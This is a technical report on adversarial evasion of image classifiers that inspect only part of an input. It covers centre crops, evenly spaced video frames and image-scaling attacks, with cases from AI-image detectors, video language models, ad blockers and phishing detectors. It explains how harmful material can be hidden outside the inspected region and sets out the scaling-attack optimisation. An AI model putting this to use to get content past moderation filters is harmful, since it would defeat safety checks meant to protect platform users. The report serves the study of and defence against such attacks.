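# Adversarial evasion of image classifiers that use fixed inspection regions

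## Why a classifier often examines only part of an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a set of categories, such as "stop sign" or "made by AI". Evasion means deliberately altering an image so that an already trained classifier assigns it to the wrong category. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the study of evasion back to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an efficient way to evade neural networks, which is to compute how the output responds to each input value and then change the values in the direction that most increases the error.

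In practice, a submitted image rarely goes straight into the network. Software first crops, shrinks or recompresses it, or picks pieces out of it, and passes the result on. Most of this research nevertheless treats the network as the whole system. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) reports that putting a single preprocessing step in front of a classifier made the best query-based attacks of the time up to seven times less effective. Many of the changes made in such an attack are lost in preprocessing and never reach the network.

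### The inspection rule and the classifier

In this report, x is the submitted image, f is the classifier, and S is the inspection rule, which selects the pixels, regions or frames of the input that reach the classifier. The system's output is f(S(x)). (Sitawarin and colleagues instead use S for the whole system and t for the preprocessor.) The inspected region is the part of an image that S passes on. Coverage is the share of the original image that can affect the classifier's output.

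If two images x and x′ differ only in places that S discards, then S(x) = S(x′), and so f(S(x)) = f(S(x′)) for any f. Using a better network does not help, because it receives the same input for both images. If the images should have different labels, the resulting error is due to S, and f may still be right about the pixels it was given.

Inspection rules differ in what determines the region.

A fixed rule takes the same coordinates from every image of a given shape. The centre crop is the standard case. A resizer's sampling grid is another, since resizing algorithms typically take only a small number of pixels from the original, as *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) points out. The usual reason for a fixed rule is that networks expect a fixed input size. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) gives 224 × 224 pixels for VGG19 and ResNet, two common image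 networks, and *Decamouflage* (2020) adds 227 × 227 for AlexNet, 299 × 299 for Inception and 200 × 66 for a self-driving network. ResNet, at least, would also run on a larger picture, since the PyTorch reference page for one version, *resnet50*, lists a minimum input of one pixel by one pixel. However, a larger picture would take more computation, and the published accuracy figures would no longer apply.

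The second reason is to limit computation. Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026) note in *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* that the computation in popular vision networks grows with the square of the image size, and that pictures online are often several megapixels. A 12-megapixel photograph has about 240 times as many pixels as a 224 × 224 input.

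Cropping can also make a classifier more accurate. Konstantinidou and colleagues study detectors of AI-generated images. These detectors depend on faint pixel-level traces that resizing tends to erase but a full-resolution crop preserves. In online shops, product photographs often carry badges and banners along the border, and a common remedy is to crop the border off. *Text-Guided Visual Representation Learning for Robust Multimodal E-Commerce Recommendation* (2026) tests centre square crops with sides 0.9 and 0.8 times the image's shorter side, which keep 81% and 64% of the area of a square photograph.

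Other rules choose the region based on the image's content. Some systems give each part of the image a saliency score, which estimates its importance, and keep the highest-scoring parts. In hard attention, a model picks a few regions and classifies the image from those alone. Visual token pruning saves computation in vision-language models, which take both images and text, by discarding the image pieces that score as unimportant. These methods let a system that can examine only a limited number of pixels use the ones that probably contain the evidence. Konstantinidou and colleagues compared centre crops with crops chosen for their rich texture. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake image above a random real one, as a percentage, where guessing gives 50. Averaged over three test sets, texture crops raised one detector's AUC from 78.8 to 89.5 and another's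 from 91.3 to 94.9. A third detector's AUC fell from 70.1 to 67.5, but that comparison deserves little weight because the paper also reports the same centre-crop figures for a different training set.

When a rule computes a score from the image to choose which region the classifier inspects, pixels outside that region can also affect the output. The region may be a tenth of the image, but any pixel that enters the score can change which tenth the classifier inspects.

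A rule for choosing the region can also use outside data, such as a map that marks which part of a fixed camera's frame is road. Examining only that part saves computation and avoids false alarms from places where nothing relevant can appear, but if the map is wrong, the region will be wrong too.

Finally, the rule can choose the region at random. Random crops are routine in training, where they give the network more varied material. OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation of the CLIP model discussed below, is typical. A copy of its code on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and their files, takes a random crop of random size during training, but resizes the image and takes a centre crop when the model is in use. Turning off random cropping after training is sensible because, with a random rule, the same picture can get different answers on two submissions.

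A rule is predictable if the attacker can work out which region it will select before submitting the image. A fixed rule is predictable because it always selects the same region. A computed rule is predictable to anyone who can run the same computation, and a map-based rule is predictable to anyone who can read the map. With a random rule, the attacker may know how likely each region is to be selected, but not which one will be.

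### How much a centre crop keeps

The standard recipe has two steps. The software first resizes the image so that its shorter side has r pixels, keeping the proportions, and then cuts a square of c × c pixels from the middle. (When a PyTorch user gives a single number as the target size, it applies to the shorter side, as Thomas explained in *Resize sanity check* on the library's forum.) If the original has longer side L and shorter side M, the resized image measures r by rL/M, and the share of its area inside the crop is

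coverage = c² / (r² × L/M) = (c/r)² × (M/L).

The factor (c/r)² accounts for the margin that the crop trims from all sides, and M/L accounts for the area lost by cropping an oblong image to a square.

ResNet-50 is a convenient example because PyTorch publishes its preprocessing settings with the weights. The weights that reproduce the original paper use r = 256 and c = 224. A square image therefore keeps (224/256)² = 76.6% of its area, and the rest never reaches the network.

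An ordinary 1024 × 768 photograph loses a larger share of its area. Its scaling ratio, the side length of the original image divided by that of the downscaled one, is 768/256 = 3, so it shrinks to 341 × 256. The crop keeps 224 × 224 = 50,176 of those 87,296 pixels, or 57.5%. In the original photograph, the crop covers a central square of 672 × 672 and leaves out strips 176 pixels wide on the left and right and 48 pixels high at the top and bottom.

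PyTorch's current default weights for ResNet-50 use r = 232, which raises the coverage of a square image to 93.2%. Software that loads ResNet-50 may therefore discard either 23% or 7% of a square image, depending on which weights it uses.

When r equals c, the crop no longer trims a fixed margin, and what it removes depends only on the image's shape. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text descriptions and can sort pictures into categories its users name, works this way. OpenAI's *Model Card* dates it to January 2021, and its page recorded about 6.4 million downloads in one month of 2026. The card also puts every deployed use out of scope, but the download count doesn't show how many users comply. Hugging Face's *clip-vit-large-patch14 / preprocessor_config.json*, a copy of OpenAI's settings, sets both the resize and the crop to 224, with centre cropping switched on. The documentation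 of Bumblebee, a separate software library, describes the same defaults, with the shortest edge resized to 224 before a centre crop.

A 16:9 image, the shape of most video, keeps 9/16 (56.25%) of its area under this recipe. For a 1920 × 1080 frame, the inspected region is the middle 1080 × 1080 square. The 420 columns of pixels on either side have no effect on the output, so a person standing in the leftmost fifth of the frame cannot change it.

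| Shape of the image | Resize to 256, crop to 224 | Resize to 232, crop to 224 | Resize to 224, crop to 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 76.6% | 93.2% | 100% |
| 4:3 | 57.4% | 69.9% | 75% |
| 16:9 | 43.1% | 52.4% | 56.25% |

(The 4:3 figure in the first column is 57.4% and not 57.5% because the formula does not round the resized width to a whole pixel.) All of these numbers are upper limits because they count every pixel inside the crop as examined, and a resizer that skips pixels lowers the true coverage.

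Designers do not have to crop images. OpenCLIP's *PreprocessCfg* offers three ways to fit an oblong image into a square. The default matches the shorter side and crops the excess. The other options are to match the longer side and fill the remaining space with a plain colour, or to squash the image to fit. Padding keeps the whole scene, but a 16:9 image then occupies only 224 × 126 pixels of a 224 × 224 input, so everything in it is smaller and harder to recognise. Squashing distorts shapes. Some newer vision-language models avoid these problems by accepting images at many resolutions.

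Even specialists can easily forget that a classifier may receive only a crop of the image. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which studies heatmaps that are supposed to show which parts of a picture drove a detector's decision, had to correct its scoring because the detector received only a square crop. Its benchmark now gives zero relevance to anything outside that crop.

### What the attacker changes, and what the attacker knows

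An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. In the best-known kind, the attacker changes nearly every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. The changes can also be visible, as they are in several attacks on inspection rules.

An adversarial patch is a small contiguous area whose pixels the attacker sets freely in order to change the output. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) puts the contrast in terms of limits: a conventional attack bounds the size of the change and lets it spread everywhere, while a patch attack bounds the area and lets the pixels inside take any value. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *PatchGuard++*, write the altered image as

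x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x″,

where p is a mask equal to 1 inside one square and 0 elsewhere, x″ is the content of the patch, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the square the original survives untouched. The attacker chooses both the content and the position.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can see only the model's outputs or has no access to the model at all. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between gray-box. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. This is the test that matters, because Vassilev and colleagues write that researchers have repeatedly published defences that looked sound against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. Xiang and Mittal therefore assume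 an attacker who knows the network's weights and every detail of the defence.

Three measures recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the model misclassifies after the attack. If a classifier is right on 80 of 100 unaltered images and an attack causes it to misclassify 60 of those 80, clean accuracy is 80% and the attack success rate is 75%. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof guarantees the correct answer under every attack in a stated class, including attacks not yet invented.

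In a system of the form f(S(x)), knowing S is separate from knowing f, though the usual labels for attacker knowledge don't clearly distinguish the two. To keep something out of a centre crop, an attacker needs to know only the resize target, the crop size and that the crop is centred, not the model's weights, gradients or training data.

These facts are often public. PyTorch instructs users to preprocess images before using its pretrained models, and the ResNet-50 weights come with a function that applies the right steps, so anyone who downloads the model also gets S. If an operator keeps the defaults, the inspection rule is public even if the operator never says which model is running, because an attacker can try the few common input sizes in turn.

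Keeping the settings secret offers limited protection. According to *Decamouflage*, an attacker can infer a service's scaling settings from a limited number of queries. Sitawarin and colleagues developed a way to identify which preprocessors a service uses, and their attacks that used this knowledge outperformed attacks that ignored it. The sevenfold protection mentioned earlier therefore applied mostly to attackers who had not tried to identify the preprocessing.

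Newer systems also reveal details of their preprocessing. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) recovered such details from deployed vision-language models, including versions of GPT and Claude, by analysing the pattern of their mistakes on a simple counting task. This was easier because most such models take their pipelines from the same few standard recipes. The method assumes that the system does not crop images, but Hu and colleagues add that outsiders can detect cropping because the answers omit content near the border.

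An attacker who knows the inspection rule can cause a wrong verdict in three ways. The attacker can hide the evidence outside the inspected region, where the classifier never receives it. If the rule depends on the image or on outside data, the attacker can change which region it selects, so that the classifier receives something harmless. Or the attacker can place a small patch inside the inspected region that outweighs everything else the classifier receives.

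## Hiding evidence outside a fixed crop or sampling grid

Two images that differ only in what S discards give f the same input, and so they get the same output. A fixed inspection rule keeps the same set of positions, K, from every image of a given shape, so an attacker can put anything at all outside K without changing the output. This invariance argument assumes nothing about f except that it receives only S(x), so it holds for a small network, a huge one and one that has never made a mistake. (If f makes random choices as it runs, each possible output has the same probability for both images.)

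K can have any shape. For a centre crop it is a rectangle, for a resizer that skips pixels it is a grid of scattered points, and for a video model it can be a few moments. If the rule picks its region from the image's content, inputs with equal S still produce equal output, but the attacker must also ensure that the change does not move the region.

### Why training the classifier does not help

Suppose the classifier f correctly labels an ordinary photograph x "harmless". An attacker then adds forbidden material to the margin that cropping discards, so the correct label for the new image x′ is "harmful". Because f receives the same crop from both images, it labels x′ "harmless" too. The attack therefore succeeds on 100% of the photographs that f labels correctly, whichever f is used, and a more accurate f gives the attacker more photographs to start from.

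Adversarial training, the usual way to make a classifier robust, trains the network on altered images generated during training, with their correct labels. When the alteration lies outside the inspected region, the network receives the same input as it did for the unaltered picture. Labeling that input "harmless" again adds no new information, while labeling it "harmful" gives the same input two different labels, so the network can do no better than choose the more common one. If a share p of the images with a given inspected region are harmful, every classifier f errs on at least the smaller of p and 1 − p of them. Training the network to reject all such images would make it reject the harmless ones too.

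Robustness normally means that small changes to the input don't change the output. A classifier that reads only a fixed region K is perfectly robust to changes outside K, which lets an attacker hide evidence there. It also means that an adversarial patch wholly outside K has no effect.

### When hiding works and when it fails

The attacker gains only if somebody sees the part of the image that the classifier discards. On a video site, viewers may get the full 1920 × 1080 frame while the filter receives only the middle 1080 columns. The operator could keep the hidden material from viewers by displaying only what the filter received, but this would cut the edges off everyone's videos.

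Larger evidence is harder to hide. In the same frame, an object 600 pixels wide that begins at the left edge has 420 columns outside the crop and 180 inside. The invariance argument no longer applies, and f may recognise the object from the 30% inside the crop. This kind of cut often makes text hard to recognise but may leave a face easy to recognise, so the outcome depends on the material and on how good f is.

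Hiding evidence outside the inspected region also fails when something else examines what the classifier skips, such as a caption filter, a human moderator or another classifier with a different crop. The attacker then needs a place that none of them checks.

### AI-image detectors with and without the surrounding post

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, tested how removing a picture's surroundings affects detectors of AI-generated images. They collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them as supposed evidence of public events, along with 638 genuine photographs. For 126 of the AI images, they ran 24 detectors on both the file as found, usually a whole social-media post, and a crop of the picture itself. There was no attacker, and the crops followed the picture instead of fixed coordinates, so the results provide little evidence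 of how often an attack would succeed.

Ten of the detectors were visual detectors, networks trained to give an image a single "fake" score. Cropping raised their mean recall, the share of AI images they flagged, by 5.00 percentage points, from about 22% to 27%. Eight were general-purpose multimodal models, such as GPT and Gemini, which take text and images and can explain their verdicts. Their mean recall fell by 12.80 points, from about 64% to 51%. (The other six, language models specialised for image forensics, gained 4.63 points.)

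Yu and colleagues then sorted the posts by what the crop had removed. A generation cue is a visible sign that AI made the picture, such as a generator's watermark or an "AI" tag. Claim text describes what the picture supposedly shows.

| What the crop removed | Posts | Change for general-purpose models | Change for visual detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation cue and claim text | 12 | −44.79 | +5.83 |
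| Generation cue only | 25 | −23.00 | +3.60 |
| Claim text only | 44 | −10.80 | +5.23 |
| Neither | 35 | +1.07 | +4.57 |
| Unclear | 10 | −6.25 | +8.00 |

The group with the largest fall has only 12 posts, but the fall was consistent. Eight models judged each post both whole and cropped, which gives 96 pairs of verdicts. In 44 pairs the model flagged the whole post but accepted the crop, and in one pair it flagged only the crop.

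The models' explanations fit this pattern. GPT rejected a post about a train, citing the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted a crop without the watermark as plausible news footage. In another post, a caption placed some cricketers together at the 2026 final. GPT questioned whether they had all been there, but without the caption it accepted the same pictures, citing their lighting. A model's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused its answer, but these explanations are more believable because the verdict changed when the cited cue was removed.

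Visual detectors can't make much use of a caption, and the rest of the post around a picture mostly interferes with detection, partly because it takes up input pixels. If a detector shrinks the whole post to a fixed size, a picture that fills half the width and half the height gets only a quarter of those pixels. Cropping the post to the picture first gives the picture all of them.

The surroundings also interfere with detection when the picture's scale doesn't change. Yu and colleagues tested this by blurring everything around the picture while keeping the picture at its original size. PE-518, a detector that shrinks its input to 518 × 518 pixels, flagged 13 of the 126 whole posts, 16 of the blurred versions and 18 of the crops, so three of its five extra detections came without any change of scale. For DDA, a detector that takes a centre crop, the counts were 41, 43 and 43. These differences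 are small, and DDA's verdicts on the blurred and cropped versions disagreed for 16 images even though the totals matched.

The average gain of 5 points also depends heavily on one detector, AIDE, which gained 23 points. The other nine gained 3.0 points on average, or about four images in 126. The genuine photographs existed in only one version, so the experiment did not measure whether cropping would also have produced more false alarms.

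Five of the ten visual detectors apply their own centre crop to the input. One of them, Effort, takes the middle 224 × 224 pixels without shrinking a large image first. On a 1080 × 1350 picture that is 3.4% of the area, and an edit confined to the rest cannot change Effort's score. The original and the edited version would then get the same score, so no threshold could separate them. This matters because forgers often alter only a small part of a real photograph. The benchmark includes 20 such edits paired with their originals, and for 17 pairs most of the 24 detectors accepted both versions. Cropping can explain only some of these failures, since PE-518 receives the whole picture and still got none of the 20 pairs right.

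The right crop depends on which classifier the operator uses. A tight crop suits a network that looks for traces of generation in the pixels, but it removes some of the best evidence for a model that reads captions and watermarks. The person who posted the fake does not have to do anything to hide that evidence. Even so, the general-purpose models flagged nearly twice as many of the cropped fakes as the visual detectors did.

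### Evenly spaced video frames

A video model that takes evenly spaced frames uses a fixed sampling grid in time. A two-minute video at 30 frames a second has 3,600 frames. If the model takes 16 of them, including the first and the last, it receives 0.4% of the frames, with gaps of 120/15 = 8 seconds between them. Two videos with the same 16 sampled frames get the same answer, whatever happens in between. If the model still takes 16 frames from a longer video, the gaps grow, reaching four minutes for an hour-long recording.

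By the same arithmetic, a classifier is sure to receive at least one frame of any event lasting d seconds only if the gaps between frames are no longer than d, so a video of L seconds needs at least L/d + 1 frames. For two-second events, that means 61 frames in a two-minute video and 1,801 in an hour-long one, which is why designers accept longer gaps.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, tested five open video models from 2024. They added violent, criminal or pornographic material that a human viewer would plainly notice to ordinary videos, then asked each model whether the video contained such material. When the material occupied a short passage of the video, the omission rate (the share of "no" answers) was between 93% and 100%, depending on the model.

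Gaps between sampled frames explain only part of the omissions. Cao and colleagues also tested videos in which the material was present throughout, so every sampled frame contained some of it. Omission rates still ranged from 71% to 99% when the material filled a small part of the picture, and from 76% to 100% when it was blended into the whole picture. The invariance argument does not cover these cases, because the frame sampler did capture the evidence.

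Cao and colleagues blame two later stages. The models merge neighbouring pieces of each frame to save computation, which weakens small details, and the language model then gives too little weight to what remains. The second explanation is supported by a test in which one model's image encoder alone recognised clearly more of the harmful videos than the complete model did. Another model, ShareGPT4Video, which selects key frames instead of evenly spaced ones, still omitted 98% of the short passages.

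The omission rates need careful interpretation, because a model that answered "no" to every question would also score 100%. At least one of the five models was not doing that, since it recognised most of the material once it filled a large part of the picture. Two others barely improved as the material grew, over a narrower range of sizes. All five were small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards, and their omission rates should not be assumed to hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. The gaps between sampled frames depend only on the sampling, so a better model that samples the same 16 frames has the same gaps.

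Cao and colleagues call for denser sampling and propose three other remedies, none of which they tested. The first is to choose frames by their relevance to the user's question. This could help when the question is about harmful content, but seems less promising when the user asks for a summary. The second is to pass randomly chosen frames through a separate image model before the video model starts, which takes more computation. The third is to give visual information more weight when the model combines it with text, but this would not help the model detect events that fall between sampled frames.

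### Ad blockers: simple and optimised evasion

Perceptual ad blockers are an early case from deployed software. Ordinary ad blockers rely on lists of web addresses and page code, so publishers keep changing their addresses and code to get around them. A perceptual ad blocker looks for what a reader would notice, such as the word "Sponsored" or the AdChoices logo that many advertising networks add to their ads. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues examined several of these programs in *AdVersarial* (2018) and attacked each stage of the programs' operation.

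The first stage of the ad blocker cuts the page into pieces for the classifier, so it determines what the classifier inspects. Ad-Highlighter, a research prototype, collected the image elements named in the page's code and compared each one with the AdChoices logo. A publisher could defeat it by splitting the logo into several image files that the browser displays side by side. Readers would still see a complete logo, but none of the fragments passed to the classifier would match it. Facebook was already doing something similar with text. It kept rewriting the code behind its "Sponsored" label so that the ad blocker uBlock Origin could not find the word, though people could still read it. This kind of evasion requires no mathematics or knowledge of the classifier.

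Tramèr and colleagues concluded that an ad blocker has to examine the page as the browser displays it, so that the software receives what the reader sees. The attacker then has to fool the classifier itself, which they showed was also possible. They computed changes too faint for readers to notice that let ads past each of seven visual classifiers. Success rates were 100%, except for one attack on a full-page detector that reached 95%. The test sets were small (30 ads for the full-page detector), but results this close to 100% leave little doubt that the attacks work.

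The conditions favoured the attacker because a blocker runs on the user's own computer, so anyone can download it and study its classifier, and it must classify content while the page loads. A moderation service that keeps its model on its own servers is in a better position. Still, publishers were already using simple evasion against the inspection rule in practice, while the optimised attacks on the classifier were a laboratory demonstration of what might come next.

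### Phishing pages

Phishing pages imitate the websites of banks and other well-known brands to steal passwords. Because real attackers make them, they are a better guide to what attackers choose to do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 the detector had been unsure about some 9,000 pages, which human experts had to sort. Most of those pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have known for decades. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) used 28 of these pages to study how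 people judge them. They mention blurry logos and added background patterns.

Attackers probably favor simple evasion methods because they take less effort. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works, and they looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past an unknown detector with as few queries as possible. The teams that came first and third, with 320 and 608 queries, relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Deployed classifiers also rarely work alone. Facebook's spam detection had four layers, some without any machine learning, and an attacker had to get past them all, so an elaborate attack on one network would be wasted if a simple rule in another layer caught the message.

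The evidence that attackers avoid optimised methods is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from one company and one month, and the sample consists of pages on which the detector had low confidence. A good optimised attack would make the detector confidently wrong, so it might never appear in that sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, but write that "we cannot prove it (yet)". The data do show that simple tricks were enough to cause problems for a commercial detector in 2022.

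A phishing page that evades a classifier must still fool a person, and simple tricks can make it less convincing. Yuan, Hao and colleagues showed phishing pages to 470 people. Three of the four kinds of altered page the researchers made deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did. Participants found the pages that had evaded the commercial detector easier to spot.

Later studies compare simple and optimised evasion directly. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven detectors, most of them on 451,514 real phishing pages. Several of the detectors find the logo on a page, match it against a list of brands and check whether the web address belongs to the matched brand. If no logo matches, they treat the page as legitimate. The result therefore depends on the logo, and a page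 without one passes even if it asks for a password.

Ji and colleagues took pages from 110 brands, gave them lookalike addresses and altered the logos. The detector Phishpedia flagged 67.7% of the pages with their original logos, 58.8% with optimised, barely visible changes to the logos, and an average of 53.0% with visible changes such as new colours, fonts or positions. Removing the logos cut the rate to 11.4%. For PhishIntention, a similar but more cautious detector, removing them cut the rate from 23.9% to 0.8%.

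This comparison is a little unfair to optimised attacks because every detector was tested on the same altered logos. Tramèr and colleagues, who tailored their changes to each classifier, did far better. The two studies suggest that optimisation works well when the attacker knows the classifier well, and that removing the evidence from the inspected region works about as well without that knowledge.

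Examining more of the page helps only if the classifier can use the extra information well. Removing the logo barely affected the two detectors Ji and colleagues tested that compare whole screenshots, but those detectors also flagged 27% and 50% of the brands' genuine pages. They caught 41% and 31% of real phishing pages that imitated brands they covered, while Phishpedia caught 88%.

Most visual phishing detectors judge a single screenshot taken soon after a page opens, so they can miss content that appears later, just as a video sampler can miss content between sampled frames. In *I can’t recognize (yet)*, Yuan, Rado and colleagues studied pages that finish appearing after the screenshot is taken. In the worst settings, detection by Phishpedia and PhishIntention fell from 100% to 0%. The main test used only 24 pages, but the invariance argument explains the result and does not depend on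 the sample. To counter the attack, the researchers built a browser extension that runs on the user's computer and warns when a page appears to delay its contents on purpose.

Using evidence beyond a page's appearance narrows the gap further. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, tried 12 evasion attacks on detectors that do not depend on appearance. The easy, realistic attacks lowered performance by 3% to 10%, and some detectors were immune to the most realistic ones. *TraceScope* (2026) describes a system that combines a page's appearance with traces of its behaviour, such as scripts that load from suspicious places. TraceScope caught 56% of phishing pages without a logo, compared with about 0% to 12% for the visual detectors tested.

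## Resizing: pixels that the classifier never receives

A resizer that reads only scattered pixels leaves gaps in a picture that are too fine for a person to notice. An attacker can change only the pixels that the resizer skips, which alters what people see without affecting the classifier's input. The attacker can also change only the pixels that the resizer reads, so that the classifier receives a different picture while people see hardly any difference. Xiao, Chen and colleagues demonstrated this kind of substitution in 2019, and researchers now call it an image-scaling attack. Quiring, Klein and colleagues worked out in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020) why the attack succeeds and which resizers prevent it.

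### Downscaling as weighted averaging and sampling

Suppose a resizer shrinks a row of n pixels to n′ pixels, so that the scaling ratio is β = n/n′. For output pixel number p, the resizer goes to position pβ in the source row, places a weighting function w (the kernel) over the pixels around that position, and adds them up according to their weights:

output(p) = Σᵤ w(pβ − u) · source(u).

The resizer computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of neighbouring source pixels, which is a convolution, and it does so only once every β pixels, which is sampling. The kernel width σ is the number of source pixels, in one direction, that it combines into one output pixel. When β is larger than σ, the resizer skips some source pixels, which then have no effect on the result. Quiring and colleagues illustrate this with a row of nine pixels and a kernel two pixels wide. The first output pixel is the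 average of the third and fourth source pixels, the second is a copy of the seventh, and the resizer ignores the other six. Within the kernel, pixels near the centre usually have the most weight.

Averaging neighboring pixels during resizing is meant to prevent aliasing, the false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart to capture fine detail. By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, a signal can be reconstructed from its samples only if there are at least two samples for each cycle of its finest detail. A wide enough averaging kernel removes detail that is too fine to keep, but a kernel two pixels wide cannot do this when the samples are eight pixels apart. Quiring and colleagues describe the attack as targeted aliasing, because the attacker adds fine detail that matches the sampling grid and turns into a chosen picture when the image is resized.

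### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let x be the source image, which people are supposed to see, and T the small target image, which the classifier is supposed to receive. The inspection rule S is the resizer. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ that turns one into the other:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² subject to ‖S(x + δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε,

with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 255. The first expression is the sum of the squared pixel changes. The constraint means that no pixel of the scaled result may differ from the target by more than a small tolerance ε. To get a forbidden picture past a filter, the attacker would use the forbidden picture as x and any harmless one as T.

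The problem does not involve the classifier f, so the same altered image works against every network behind the same resizer, including one that is immune to ordinary adversarial examples. The attacker needs to know only the scaling algorithm and the output size.

The problem is also much easier to solve than that of attacking a neural network. Common libraries shrink an image horizontally and then vertically, so resizing multiplies the image by two fixed matrices, S(x) = LxR. The attacker therefore minimises a sum of squares under linear constraints, which is a standard problem with reliable solvers. Xiao and colleagues split it further into separate problems for single rows and columns.

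### How many pixels count

An attacker can always force the resizer to output T, for instance by painting over the source completely. The difficulty is keeping the source recognisable, and this depends on how few pixels the attacker has to change. Quiring and colleagues bound the share r of source pixels that the resizer considers:

r ≤ (σₕ σᵥ) / (βₕ βᵥ),

where the subscripts stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. (If the right-hand side exceeds 1, the kernels overlap and some pixels count more than once.)

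Shrinking an image from 1792 × 1792 pixels to 224 × 224 reduces each side by a factor of 8. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one source pixel for each output pixel, so it uses 50,176 of the 3.2 million source pixels. The table gives the share of pixels that other algorithms use, with the kernel widths that Quiring and colleagues found in the code of OpenCV, TensorFlow's image module, and Pillow, which PyTorch used.

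| Algorithm | Kernel width in OpenCV and TensorFlow | Largest share of pixels used at ratio 8 | Kernel width in Pillow | Largest share of pixels used at ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1/64 (1.6%) | 1 | 1/64 (1.6%) |
| Bilinear | 2 | 4/64 (6.3%) | 2β = 16 | all |
| Bicubic | 4 | 16/64 (25%) | 4β = 32 | all |
| Area | β = 8 | all | β = 8 | all |

"Bilinear" resizing used a kernel of fixed width in OpenCV and TensorFlow, but in Pillow the kernel widened with the downscaling ratio. A developer who moved a model from one library to another could therefore change its exposure to this attack even though the setting was still called "bilinear".

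The attacker can raise the ratio by submitting a larger image. When the kernel width is fixed, each doubling of the side length cuts the share of pixels used to a quarter. Wide kernels can also use fewer pixels than the table suggests. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, OpenCV and TensorFlow in effect use nearest-neighbour scaling when the ratio is an odd whole number. An attacker who chooses an image size that gives such a ratio can therefore ignore the difference between the algorithms.

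Skipped pixels also reduce the coverage of a centre crop. The 1024 × 768 photograph in the first section kept 57.5% of its area after being resized at ratio 3 and cropped. A fixed bilinear kernel uses at most 4/9 of the pixels inside that crop, so coverage falls to at most about 26%.

The scaling kernel strongly affects how visible the attack is. Suppose the attacker wants to shift one output pixel by d grey levels, and the kernels do not overlap. If the source pixels have weights a₁, a₂, … that add up to 1, the smallest sufficient change has a sum of squares of d²/Σaᵢ². This is d² for nearest-neighbour scaling, where a single pixel has all the weight, and 64d² for area scaling at ratio 8, where each of 64 pixels has a weight of 1/64.

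Quiring and colleagues use the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic score in decibels, to measure how closely the altered image resembles the source. They treat scores above 25 as a strong match and scores below 15 as a failed attack. For a uniform shift of 100 grey levels, the calculated score is about 26 decibels for nearest-neighbour scaling, 20 for bilinear scaling with a fixed kernel, and 8 for area scaling.

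### The experiment with three libraries and 36 people

To test the theory, Quiring and colleagues drew 600 source images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and paired each with a random target image from a different class. They chose 120 source images for each of five ranges of scaling ratio between 2 and 10. The classifier was VGG19, which takes images of 224 × 224 pixels. They counted the substitution as successful if VGG19's five most likely labels for the scaled image included at least one of its five most likely labels for the target.

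By this generous measure, the attack succeeded against every combination of library and algorithm tested, except that it reached only 87% with Pillow's bilinear scaling. (This part of the experiment left out area scaling, which the original attack could not handle.)

Thirty-six people then looked at three altered pictures from each range of ratios and said whether they could see the source object, the hidden target or something unrelated. The attack counted as hidden only if a participant picked the source and nothing else. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most manipulations went unnoticed once the ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, the participants spotted the target every time.

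The participants could see the target's name, so they were probably more alert than someone scrolling through pictures online. This makes the successful attacks more impressive and the result for Pillow slightly less so, since a casual viewer might miss traces that the participants found. A ratio of 5 is not unusual, because for a 224-pixel input it corresponds to an image 1,120 pixels across, which is smaller than most phone photographs.

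### Resizers that use every pixel

According to this analysis, a safe resizer uses every source pixel, which requires σ ≥ β, and weights them equally. Area scaling does both because each output pixel is the unweighted average of the block it replaces.

Quiring and colleagues designed two new attacks for area scaling. One spread a small change over the whole block, and the other pushed as few pixels as possible to black or white. Both produced the target and ruined the source picture in every case. The average resemblance to the source was 8.6 decibels for the first method and 6.7 for the second, close to what the calculation above predicts. The second method usually had to change about half of all pixels, and never fewer than 28%. Letting the attacker choose the source picture that best suited the target raised the scores to 16 and 12 decibels, but the target was still visible in every image.

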